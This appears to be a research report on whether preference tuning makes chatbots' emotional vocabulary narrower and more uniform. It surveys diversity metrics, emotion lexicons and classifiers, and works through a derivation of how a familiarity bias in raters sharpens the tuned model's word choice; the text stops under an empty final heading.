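# Homogenization of emotional vocabulary in text produced by aligned chatbots

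## What emotional vocabulary is and how chatbots are tuned

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, which its developers have trained further so that people like its answers. The question here is whether that further training narrows the model's emotional vocabulary, and what follows if it does. The question matters because so many people use these models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users at over one billion and names help with writing as the most common purpose. If the models' emotional vocabulary is narrow, much human writing could become narrow too, and later models will learn from that writing.

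Suppose five people tell a friend about a bad week. One writes "I'm livid, I've snapped at everyone since Tuesday". The others are "gutted, that's the third rejection this month", "so ashamed about that meeting I could crawl under the desk", "just numb", and "knackered and, weirdly, a bit giddy". If a chatbot put each person's news into words, all five might get something like "It's been a challenging week and I'm feeling a little overwhelmed, but I'm taking things one day at a time." That sentence is true of all five, but a reader couldn't tell from it who was angry and who was ashamed.

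The chatbot's line is an illustration, not a quotation from a study, but there is some evidence for the habit it shows. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit, and labelled each part of a reply by its function, such as paraphrasing the problem, validating the feeling or giving advice. A single template of these functions fitted 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% in a held-out sample. Human replies varied more. The study examined patterns of consolation rather than the choice of emotional words, so it only makes the example plausible.

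### Words for feelings

Emotional vocabulary means the set of words a writer or model uses to name or convey feelings, and how evenly it uses them. *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being* (Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between an active vocabulary, the words a person produces unprompted, and a passive one, the words a person can recognize. This report concerns active vocabulary, such as whether a chatbot writes "wistful" when nobody has asked for the word. Any current chatbot can define it. A word can also convey a feeling without naming it. In an example from *Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2017), "dejected" has sadness in its meaning, while "failure" is only often associated with sadness.

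In free-flowing essays by 1,567 college students, Vine and colleagues found that about 6% of the words had an emotional tone, but that a student used only about one distinct negative emotion word and one distinct positive one per 200 words. Students whose essays were more negative in tone also used more different negative words (a correlation of 0.61). Vocabulary size and tone are still distinct, because many of the links the researchers found between vocabulary and well-being remained after they controlled for tone.

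Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, describe the standard map of feelings, the circumplex model, which sets the two at right angles, with one axis running from pleasure to displeasure and the other from alert to sleepy. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, gives an example for each corner: "party" is positive and active, "flower" positive and inactive, "murderer" negative and active, and "negligent" negative and inactive. His list scores some 55,000 English words and phrases from −1 to 1 on each dimension. Much of the research depends on emotion lexicons like this one. The phrase "positive affect" can mislead readers of that research, because in a common version of the map it means feelings that are both pleasant and activated, such as excitement,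 and excludes plain happiness. LaRowe and colleagues sampled 140 psychology articles and found that over half of those using that version showed signs of misreading it.

Intensity is how far a feeling lies from neutral. On the 0-to-1 anger scale in Mohammad's 2017 lexicon, "outraged" scores 0.964, "agitated" 0.630 and "suspicious" 0.484. Liang, van Hout and van Heuven (2026), in *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures*, warn against treating intensity and arousal as interchangeable, since an intense emotion can be low in arousal. Deep grief would be an example. But when they asked Dutch and Korean listeners to rate acted voices, the high-arousal emotions generally got higher intensity ratings. A study that measures one will probably pick up some of the other.

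### Four meanings of "narrowing"

People who complain that chatbots flatten emotion may mean any of four things. The first is a smaller range, with fewer different emotional words or less even use of them. The second is a shift in average tone, so that everything sounds upbeat or everything sounds calm. The third, called blunting, is a drift toward neutral, with feelings expressed more weakly. The fourth, called homogenization, is that texts by different writers, or in answer to different prompts, become more alike.

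Any of these can happen without the other three. Suppose Ana and Ben each send a message about their week, with one emotional word for Monday and one for Friday:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer different words | Ana: furious, livid. Ben: gutted, heartbroken. | Ana: furious, furious. Ben: gutted, gutted. |
| Average tone | Ana: furious, livid. Ben: gutted, heartbroken. | Ana: thrilled, ecstatic. Ben: proud, triumphant. |
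| Intensity | Ana: desolate, blissful. Ben: grief-stricken, adoring. | Ana: low, content. Ben: wistful, fond. |
| Difference between texts | Ana: furious, furious. Ben: gutted, gutted. | Ana: furious, gutted. Ben: furious, gutted. |

In the top row, four emotional words become two, but the messages stay as unhappy and as strong as before and still share no emotional word. When the tone changes, there are still four strong words, and the writers can still be told apart. The intensity example needs a week with both good and bad in it, because the two then weaken together and the average tone stays roughly the same. In the bottom row, the two messages together contain exactly the same words as before and each writer's vocabulary is more varied, but nobody could now tell Ana from Ben.

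Different kinds of narrowing can also occur separately in real data. When Abdulhai and colleagues had three commercial models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, the essays became more alike in meaning, but the amount of both positive and negative language roughly doubled. Text can therefore become more homogeneous without becoming muted. Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled repeated answers to the same creative-writing prompts from a model before and after its full course of tuning. A score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Finding one kind of narrowing therefore does not establish the others, and a study's conclusion can depend on its choice of measure, which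 the next section discusses.

### How developers make a chatbot

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The developer trains a model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from the base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and what looks like web-page filler. Since a base model imitates text of every sort, one would expect it to continue an angry forum post angrily and a letter of condolence gently.

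Instruction training turns this into a model that answers questions. The developer keeps training the model to predict the next token, but now on carefully chosen examples of questions with good responses. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through this and the later stages, responds to the same words about 2006 with two tidy sentences on Bush and his terms of office. Emotional wording can already change at this stage, because if the example answers all share one even, considerate register, the model will learn that register along with the format.

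Preference tuning comes next, and it is the stage suspected of homogenizing emotional vocabulary. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. In the classic method, the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the instruction-trained language model with an altered output. The reward model gives each response a single score and learns to score preferred responses higher. That score combines the effects of accuracy, length and a soothing tone, so it does not show why people preferred a response.

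The developer then uses that number to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates a batch of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high scorers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Lambert notes that instruction training corrects the model token by token toward one given answer, while preference tuning uses judgments of whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Blunt or furious wording that would only have been rare among the instruction examples can therefore count against a response in preference tuning.

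Lambert shows why style matters with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One includes the phrase "stop overthinking it". The warmer one begins "That sounds really stressful, and it's a normal reaction" and then gives practical tips. The second reply is structured much like the ones Gueorguieva and colleagues repeatedly found. Lambert credits RLHF with the warm and engaging answers that users now expect.

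In preference tuning, the judge is often another model used in place of human judges. Many recent chatbots are also trained further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so this training doesn't depend directly on anyone's taste. The term "aligned chatbot" usually refers to a model that has had at least instruction training and preference tuning.

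### The causal chain, and why it is hard to test

The worry about emotional vocabulary is a chain of claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. People who compare answers favour some emotional wordings over others.
2. Tuning on their choices makes the favoured wordings more likely in the model and the rest rarer.
3. The text that users receive therefore has a narrower emotional vocabulary.
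4. People paste, edit or imitate that text, and their own writing moves the same way.
5. Developers collect the resulting mixture as training data for the next models.

Some of these could be true and others false. People may well copy a chatbot's phrasing whatever made it narrow. If the instruction examples were the cause, the effect on human writing would be just as real, but changing how raters choose would do little about it. Equally, proof that tuning narrows a model would not show whether anybody's prose has changed. There is little doubt that people are exposed to chatbot text. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that found language models had generated or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

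The effect of tuning is hard to isolate. The most natural study compares chatbot text with human text, which shows what readers are likely to encounter but not what causes any difference. The chatbot also has its own pretraining data, instruction examples and, usually, a prompt that no human writer saw. Gueorguieva and colleagues, for instance, set a 150-word limit for the models but none for the people.

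The comparison also depends on which people are sampled. In the same researchers' two human groups, hired writers with a background in psychology mentioned an experience of their own in 17.2% of replies, while Reddit commenters did so in 68.2%. Fiction varies too. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, ran an emotion classifier over the sentences of human short stories and found conflict, surprise or curiosity in about 41% of them in *The New Yorker* but only about 23% on StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. A model that scored 25% would seem much flatter than the magazine's writers but about as expressive as the website's.

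To isolate the effect of tuning, a researcher has to compare a tuned model with the same model before tuning, so that the pretraining data are the same. Studying only tuned chatbots can mislead even about simple trends. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models produce text more varied in meaning than smaller ones do, but that after tuning, the larger models produce less varied text than the smaller ones.

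Comparing a model before and after tuning is difficult because the base model has not been trained on chat prompts. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of expressed distress in three model families, addresses this by supplying the opening of a reply, for instance its first 20 tokens, and having both the base model and the tuned model continue it. The study found that later training amplified distress in Gemma, Google's family of open models, so researchers should not assume the direction of the effect. Li and colleagues gave their base model only the opening of a story, but gave their tuned models the same opening with an instruction to continue it. They acknowledge that their comparison of the base model with the instruction-trained model therefore mixes a change of training with a change of prompt.

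Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot also combines the effects of instruction training and preference tuning, which can be very different in size. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release a copy from every stage, and measured how much the meaning of repeated answers varied across 15 tasks. The finished versions kept similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%. In the version built to reason at length before answering, instruction training had removed 62 percentage points and preference tuning with DPO only 4, while in the ordinary assistant they had removed 38 and 23. Someone who compared only the base and finished models could not have seen this difference, and might have blamed human preferences for a loss that, in the reasoning version, came almost entirely from imitating example answers during instruction training.

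The most informative comparison is between an instruction-trained model and the same model after preference tuning, given the same prompt. The four stages that Li and colleagues study include this comparison. From the first stage to the last, they find fewer sentences expressing conflict, surprise and curiosity, and more neutral ones. Their classifier gives each sentence a single label, though, so more neutral sentences could mean milder words, fewer emotional words or calmer scenes.

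## How the range of emotional language is measured

Li and colleagues' classifier could not distinguish the use of milder emotional words from the use of fewer emotional words, and other instruments have different limitations. General measures of diversity count emotional words such as "gutted" the same way as neutral words such as "table". Measures of emotion mostly record how much emotion a text expresses, or what kind, but not how many different words express it. Very few instruments measure the variety of emotional words directly, so most studies of chatbots have to infer it.

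### Counting different words

The oldest measure of diversity is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) gives the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has five types and seven tokens, so its ratio is 5/7, or 0.71.

The ratio of distinct words (types) to total words falls as a text gets longer, because the writer repeats more words. In the first presidential debate of 2024, Donald Trump spoke 8,064 words of 1,184 types, a ratio of 0.147. Joe Biden spoke 6,729 words of 1,193 types, a ratio of 0.177. Labbé and colleagues estimate that Trump would have used 1,062 types if he had spoken only as much as Biden, which would raise his ratio to 0.158. Biden did have the richer vocabulary, but the raw ratios exaggerate the gap. Chatbots and people seldom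 write to the same length, so comparing their raw ratios can mislead in the same way.

The effect of text length is usually reduced by using the moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR. A program computes the ratio for the first 50 words, say, moves the window along by one word, computes it again, and averages the results. Because every window is the same length, the length of the whole text has little effect on the score. But MATTR only detects repetition within a window, so a chatbot can use "overwhelmed" once every hundred words without lowering its score.

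Engineers often report distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Distinct-2 counts pairs. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) points out that this is a type-token ratio for sequences and has the same problem with length. None of these scores measures the quality of the text. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score almost perfectly on all three, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, notes that for this reason researchers rarely use diversity scores alone.

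### Comparing texts with each other

Measuring homogenization requires comparing texts with each other, and the best-known measure for this is self-BLEU. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much a text's short word sequences overlap with those in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average score when each text in a collection is compared with all the others, so a lower value means more diversity. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) warns, so a thousand texts need about a million comparisons.

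Self-BLEU detects little overlap between long texts on different subjects. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) applied it to news summaries by people and by six models, and on one of its two datasets every score lay between 0 and 0.047. Even if the models had described every bereaved family as "heartbroken", the scores would barely have changed.

The same study also recommends reporting a compression ratio. The researchers join all the texts from one source, compress the file with gzip, and divide the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. The ratio takes almost no time to compute and agrees closely with most of the slower scores, but like them it is sensitive to text length. When the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest, the models' summaries scored as less diverse than the human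 ones on both compression ratio and self-BLEU.

Measures of word overlap miss paraphrases, which embeddings are meant to catch. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, placing similar texts close together, and the researcher averages the distance between all pairs. Which texts count as similar depends entirely on the embedding model. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model built for meaning, the average distance was 0.825 for the people and 0.824 for the language models. With one built for style, it was 0.348 for the people and 0.089 for the language models. Someone could therefore cite the same essays as evidence that language models write as variously as people or that they write far more uniformly.

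The style result is more suggestive for emotional vocabulary, but style also includes punctuation, capitals and formality, so the score does not show how much of the gap comes from words for feelings. Some embedding scores barely differ from one set of texts to another. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, human and machine summaries all scored between 0.667 and 0.702 on a similarity measure built on BERT, an older embedding model.

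### Varied essays that resemble each other

Chatbots can score higher than people on diversity within a text without being more diverse between texts. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) gave 240 people an essay question from an English test, on whether broad knowledge is better than specialization. They put the same question thirty times to each of four ChatGPT models. The chatbots' essays had an average MATTR (evidently the number of different words per 50-word window) of 42.99, compared with 38.49 for the human essays. The newer models scored highest. Among the people, scores did not differ significantly by education level, from high school to doctorate.

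The chatbots had the more varied vocabulary on this measure, and the difference is too large to be chance. But this doesn't refute homogenization, because MATTR never compares one essay with another. If ChatGPT had returned the same essay 120 times, and that essay scored 43, the average would still be 43.

The study offers a hint about how similar the essays are to one another. The standard deviation of the scores, roughly their typical distance from the average, was between 0.57 and 0.81 within each model and between 1.57 and 2.09 within each human group. Essays from the same model therefore differed less in how much they repeated words than essays from the same human group did. This is weak evidence of similarity, since two essays can have equal MATTR scores and no content words in common. Kendro and colleagues also mention that they paid participants a flat rate, so some may have hurried,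 and that earlier studies found either lower diversity in chatbots' writing than in people's or mixed results.

Other studies also find varied words combined with uniform patterns of use. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) measured entropy, which is higher when a text uses more items and uses them more evenly. Most models scored higher than human journalists for words, but all of them scored lower for grammatical constructions (3.221 to 3.284, against 3.342 for the journalists). The pooled output of all the models scored 3.265 for constructions, below the most varied single model. Pooling should have raised the score if the models favoured different constructions, but they mostly favoured the same common ones.

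The models' lead in the number of different words may also disappear across large collections of text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use a wider range of words and phrases than language models do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' texts and 870 times in the human ones.

None of these three comparisons concerns emotional words. An essay on the merits of specialization needs hardly any, and even more personal writing has too few to change a general score much. For example, a 1,000-word text might have 400 different words, ten of which name feelings. If a chatbot replaces all ten with "happy", the text loses nine types and its type-token ratio falls from 0.400 to 0.391. The text has lost nine-tenths of its emotional vocabulary, but its ratio has changed less than Trump's would have if he had spoken less.

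### What emotion lexicons count

Researchers first identify the emotion words in a text using a lexicon. The most widely used program for this is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which compares each word of a text with its category lists and reports the matches in each category as a percentage of all words. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion.

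The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, assigns words to eight emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation. In *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2013) describe paying online workers to judge the words. They asked the workers whether a word was "associated with" an emotion rather than whether it "evokes" the emotion, because people agreed markedly more on the first question.

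Association is a loose criterion that admits words such as "party", which only suggests joy, as Mohammad (2020) notes in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, a guide to the faults of his own lists. The samples in *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) include "arguments", "confront" and "friction" for anger, "beach" and "doll" for joy, and "cloudy" and "blue" for sadness. A calm essay on the arguments for and against school uniforms will therefore register some anger, and a weather forecast will register some sadness. This is a serious fault in a study of range, because a chatbot that covers more topics will seem to have a wider emotional vocabulary.

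Words with several meanings add to the problem because the program cannot identify which sense a writer intended. According to *From Once Upon a Time to Happily Ever After* (2013), the lexicon's makers collected judgments for about 24,200 word-sense pairs, then merged them into about 14,200 words by giving each word every emotion that any of its senses had.

Lexicons also ignore the surrounding words. *Reflecting on Existential Threats Elicits Self-Reported Negative Affect but No Physiological Arousal*, a psychology study that used LIWC, warns that the program counts "not happy" as a positive expression. Irony and slang cause similar errors. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compared the tweets of American counties with residents' reported well-being and found that the supposedly positive words "lol" and "love" were more frequent where people were less happy. In *Is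 LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant checked the program's coding by hand on posts by a small sample of eight users. In the worst categories, only 49.6% of the words the program had included belonged there, and it found only 41.7% of the words that did.

Mohammad advises using large amounts of text, comparing one body of text with another, and never judging a single sentence by its words. He also recommends claiming only that the use of anger words grew, not that anger did. Comparison helps because an error that affects both sides equally cancels out, but an error may not affect human and chatbot text equally. If people write "lol" and "not happy" more often than chatbots do, the lexicon will overstate the positivity of human text more than that of chatbot text.

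Lists that score intensity could in principle detect blunting, but their coverage is narrower. The NRC intensity list has 4,192 words and covers only anger, fear, sadness and joy, according to the overview in *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019). Because it leaves out disgust, it could miss a chatbot's change from "revolted" to "put off".

### The emotion vocabulary rate and the effective number of words

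Even a perfect lexicon would measure the wrong thing if the researcher used it only to calculate a share. As Vine and colleagues point out, LIWC in its normal use gives the same score to a text with ten different emotion words and a text that repeats one of them ten times. For their study of students and bloggers, which linked emotion vocabulary to well-being, they defined a rate that counts each word once:

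> Emotion vocabulary rate = (number of different emotion words ÷ total number of words) × 100

Their list is deliberately short, with 92 negative and 53 positive words. It includes words that primarily name feelings, such as "disheartened", and excludes words that only have emotional associations, such as "victory" and "fight". This avoids much of the NRC list's problem of counting words that reflect a text's topic as emotional language. "Sad", "sadly" and "sadness" count as one word. Some ambiguity remains, since "alone" is on the list but does not always describe a feeling.

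The researchers' example is "he was so angry at me, but sadly there was nothing I could do". Two of its 14 words are emotional, so the rate is 2/14 × 100, or 14.29, and the share of emotional words is also 14.29%. If the sentence is written twice, the share stays the same, because four of the 28 words are emotional, but the rate drops to 7.14, because there are only two different emotional words.

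Vine and colleagues' rate still depends on text length. They divided the number of different emotional words by the word count to remove the effect of length, but this type-token ratio falls as a text grows. Their students' essays averaged 665 words and had a mean rate of 0.55 for negative words. The bloggers, who often wrote for years, averaged 0.29. Part of that gap must reflect subject matter, since the essay task asked for thoughts and feelings and many blogs were dry. Part of it is probably due to length. A fair comparison of chatbots and people on this rate needs texts of equal length.

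The rate also takes no account of how evenly a writer uses the words. Imagine two sets of texts, each with 2,000 words in all and 100 emotional words of ten kinds:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| How often each word occurs | ten words, 10 times each | "happy" 55 times, nine others 5 times each |
| Share of emotional words | 5% | 5% |
| Different emotional words | 10 | 10 |
| Emotion vocabulary rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
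| Effective number of words | 10 | about 5.3 |

Only the effective number of words, in the last row, shows that "happy" dominates set B. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each word's share of all the emotional words. In set A every p is 0.1, so the entropy is ln 10 and the effective number is 10. In set B, "happy" has a p of 0.55 and contributes 0.329 to the entropy. The other nine words each have a p of 0.05 and contribute 0.150, for a total of 1.348. The entropy is therefore 1.677, and the effective number is about 5.3. Set B is as diverse as a vocabulary of about five equally used words, although it contains ten.

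*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) applies the same formula to ratings. The researchers had models and people rate social emotions from 1 to 6 and calculated how many of the six points each group effectively used. People generally used more points than models did, except in a few cases where the models played Latin American characters.

Entropy is one of several measures of evenness, and they can rank the same texts differently. Simpson concentration, the sum of the squared shares, gives the most common words more weight than entropy does. Its reciprocal is 10 for set A and 3.1 for set B. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and machine answers to marketing questions and found that ChatGPT 5.1 had lower lexical diversity than Gemini 2.5 but higher entropy. The human answers used words evenly overall but still shared some very common ones.

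The effective number can describe a single text or a whole collection, and a study of homogenization needs both. Suppose set A consists of ten letters with ten emotional words each. If every letter uses the same ten words once, the collection and the average letter both score 10, although the letters are emotionally interchangeable. If each letter instead repeats a single word that no other letter contains, the collection still scores 10, but the average letter scores 1 because each letter is monotonous. Reporting only the average per letter would therefore give the interchangeable letters the better score, much as MATTR did with ChatGPT's essays.

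### Classifiers and regressors

Word counts miss the grief in a sentence like "She left his coat on the hook for a year", which never names the emotion. Emotion classifiers, which are models trained on texts that human readers have labeled by emotion, can sometimes detect it. For each new sentence, a classifier returns either one label or a probability for every label on its list. Because it processes the whole sentence, it may also handle negation and irony.

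However, a classifier can't distinguish emotions more finely than its list of labels allows. If the list has one label for sadness, a chatbot that replaces "gutted", "wistful" and "bereft" with "sad" will get the same labels as before. A classifier can therefore show that some emotions have become rarer, but it reveals little about vocabulary. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) describes models that score the intensity of eight emotions instead of choosing among them. These scores can separate faint sadness from strong sadness, but they don't show which words expressed it.

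A valence-arousal regressor gives a text one score for valence and one for arousal. These scores suit questions about tone and blunting, but very different feelings can have nearly the same scores. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), an entry in a competition on predicting valence and arousal, used a grid with five steps of valence and three of arousal, with "jittery, nervous" in the corner for unpleasant, activated states. Fury would have to go in the same corner, so a chatbot that turned every angry message into an anxious one could leave the scores unchanged.

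Arousal is also harder to measure than valence. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derived scores for single words from a language model's internal representations, which correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The researchers attribute the gap to the fact that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not convey. The gap is smaller for whole sentences, but it remains. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained a regressor on EmoBank, a collection of sentences with human ratings. Its agreement with those ratings was 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 would be perfect. A finding that chatbots have become calmer therefore deserves more doubt than a finding that they have become more cheerful.

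Even when scores are accurate, summarizing them with a correlation can hide a loss of emotional intensity. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for replies with a valence of −1, 0 and +1, and the replies measure −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the replies rise in step with the requests, but they have only a fifth of the requested intensity. Kim and Khalid found a similar pattern in a model they had tuned to follow such requests. Requested and measured valence had a correlation of 0.94, but measured valence changed only about a quarter as much as requested valence. They argue that earlier evaluations missed the loss because they relied on correlation or on the direction of change.

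The regressor itself could cause some of that compression. Most sentences in EmoBank are close to neutral, and a model trained on such data tends to predict moderate values even for extreme text. Kim and Khalid got the same result with a second regressor, so a quirk of the first is unlikely to explain it. But all their experiments used EmoBank, so the two regressors may share a bias. They did not ask human readers how strong the replies felt.

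## Why training on human preferences can narrow word choice

Preference tuning makes a word such as "gutted" rarer, without banning it, if replies that contain it tend to score slightly worse. A short derivation shows what raters must prefer for emotional vocabulary to narrow.

### From scores to probabilities

RLHF, with its reward for high scores and its penalty for drift, looks for the probabilities that maximize

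> average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. π₀ stands for the model's probabilities before preference tuning and π for its probabilities afterwards. The KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the tuned model's responses, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β is the weight of the penalty on this change. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to raise its score.

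This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]. Give every response a weight w(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of all the weights. In terms of w, the same quantity equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ w/Z). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second part is a loss that disappears only when π equals w/Z. The best probabilities are therefore

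> π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The tuned probability is the starting probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

Tuning doesn't change the relative odds of two replies with the same score, so it doesn't favour common words by itself. If raters slightly preferred rare words, moderate tuning could even widen the vocabulary. Because the formula multiplies each wording's starting probability, a wording with no chance of appearing at the start still has none at the end. In practice, the same is true of a wording that never appears among the sampled responses.

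Small differences in reward score can have a large effect on word choice. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often raters would choose one response over the other. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% to 45% split. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. At that value, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. Suppose "I'm livid" and "I'm really annoyed" start out equally likely and 55% of raters prefer the second. At the optimum, the model writes the second 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves toward it, so a slim majority's preference can come to dominate the model's word choice.

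### Typicality bias

A slim majority of raters could favour common or rare wording, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters consistently lean toward familiar wording, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on older findings in psychology that people come to like things they have met often (the mere-exposure effect) and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

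To put this into the formula, they split the reward into the response's real merit and a bonus for familiarity:

> r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π₀(y | x)

The familiarity of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the base model, which imitates the way people usually write. The number α is the strength of the bias. (The full version has a noise term as well, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels out.) Dividing the bonus by β and taking the exponential gives π₀ raised to the power α/β. Multiplied by the π₀ that was already in the solution, this becomes

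> π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Whenever several responses have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power matters. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, so common responses gain and rare ones lose.

Take a chatbot that is consoling someone whose team has lost a final, and four words that would serve equally well:

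| | Before tuning | Power 2 (α = β) | Power 5 (α = 4β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sad" | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| "upset" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| "gutted" | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| "crestfallen" | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Effective number of words | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

For power 2, the squares of the starting probabilities are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each square by 0.30 gives the second column. In 10,000 such replies, "crestfallen" would go from 1,000 appearances to about 333 with power 2 and about 8 with power 5. This can happen even if no rater dislikes the word, as long as raters choose a different word when replies are otherwise tied.

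For simplicity, the example treats each reply as a single word. The formula applies to whole replies, so an unusual word for a feeling could become more likely if it appeared in a typical reply. The example also assumes that the model representing what raters find familiar is the one that tuning starts from, as Zhang and colleagues do by using the base model for both. In practice, the penalty usually ties the chatbot to its instruction-trained version, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. The familiarity bonus then multiplies that version's probabilities by a power of the base model's, which still favours common wording but no longer simply sharpens a single distribution.

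*Verbalized Sampling* presents evidence that α is positive. It used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with that of GLM 4.5, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

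It is less certain whether this is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, grammar and tact, and clear, grammatical text is also more probable. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect better writing rather than bias. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula to predict how much word choice will narrow, because the researchers used the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the whole response. And the raters judged helpfulness in general, so the ratings don't directly show whether they preferred "sad" to "crestfallen".

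### Asking for several answers at once

If tuning has sharpened the choice of a single answer, the alternatives may still be in the model. When the researchers asked a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee, it returned the same joke every time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for five responses together with their probabilities. The most typical reply to that request is a varied list. The scores below are averages over several models and run from 0, when all the answers mean the same, to 100:

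| | One answer per request | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and the researchers estimate that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human judges also rated pairs of poems as less similar with verbalized sampling (2.39) than with ordinary requests (1.90), on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

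However, more than half of the gain in each row came from just asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from also asking for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does. When asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling (93.8% against 92.4%).

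The remedy's success doesn't confirm the proposed cause either, because a model that had lost variety by imitating uniform examples, or by learning the taste of a slim majority, might also produce a varied list on request. The result does show that much of the variety survives tuning. Developers can also preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists training methods that protect good but unusual responses.

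### How reward models score single words

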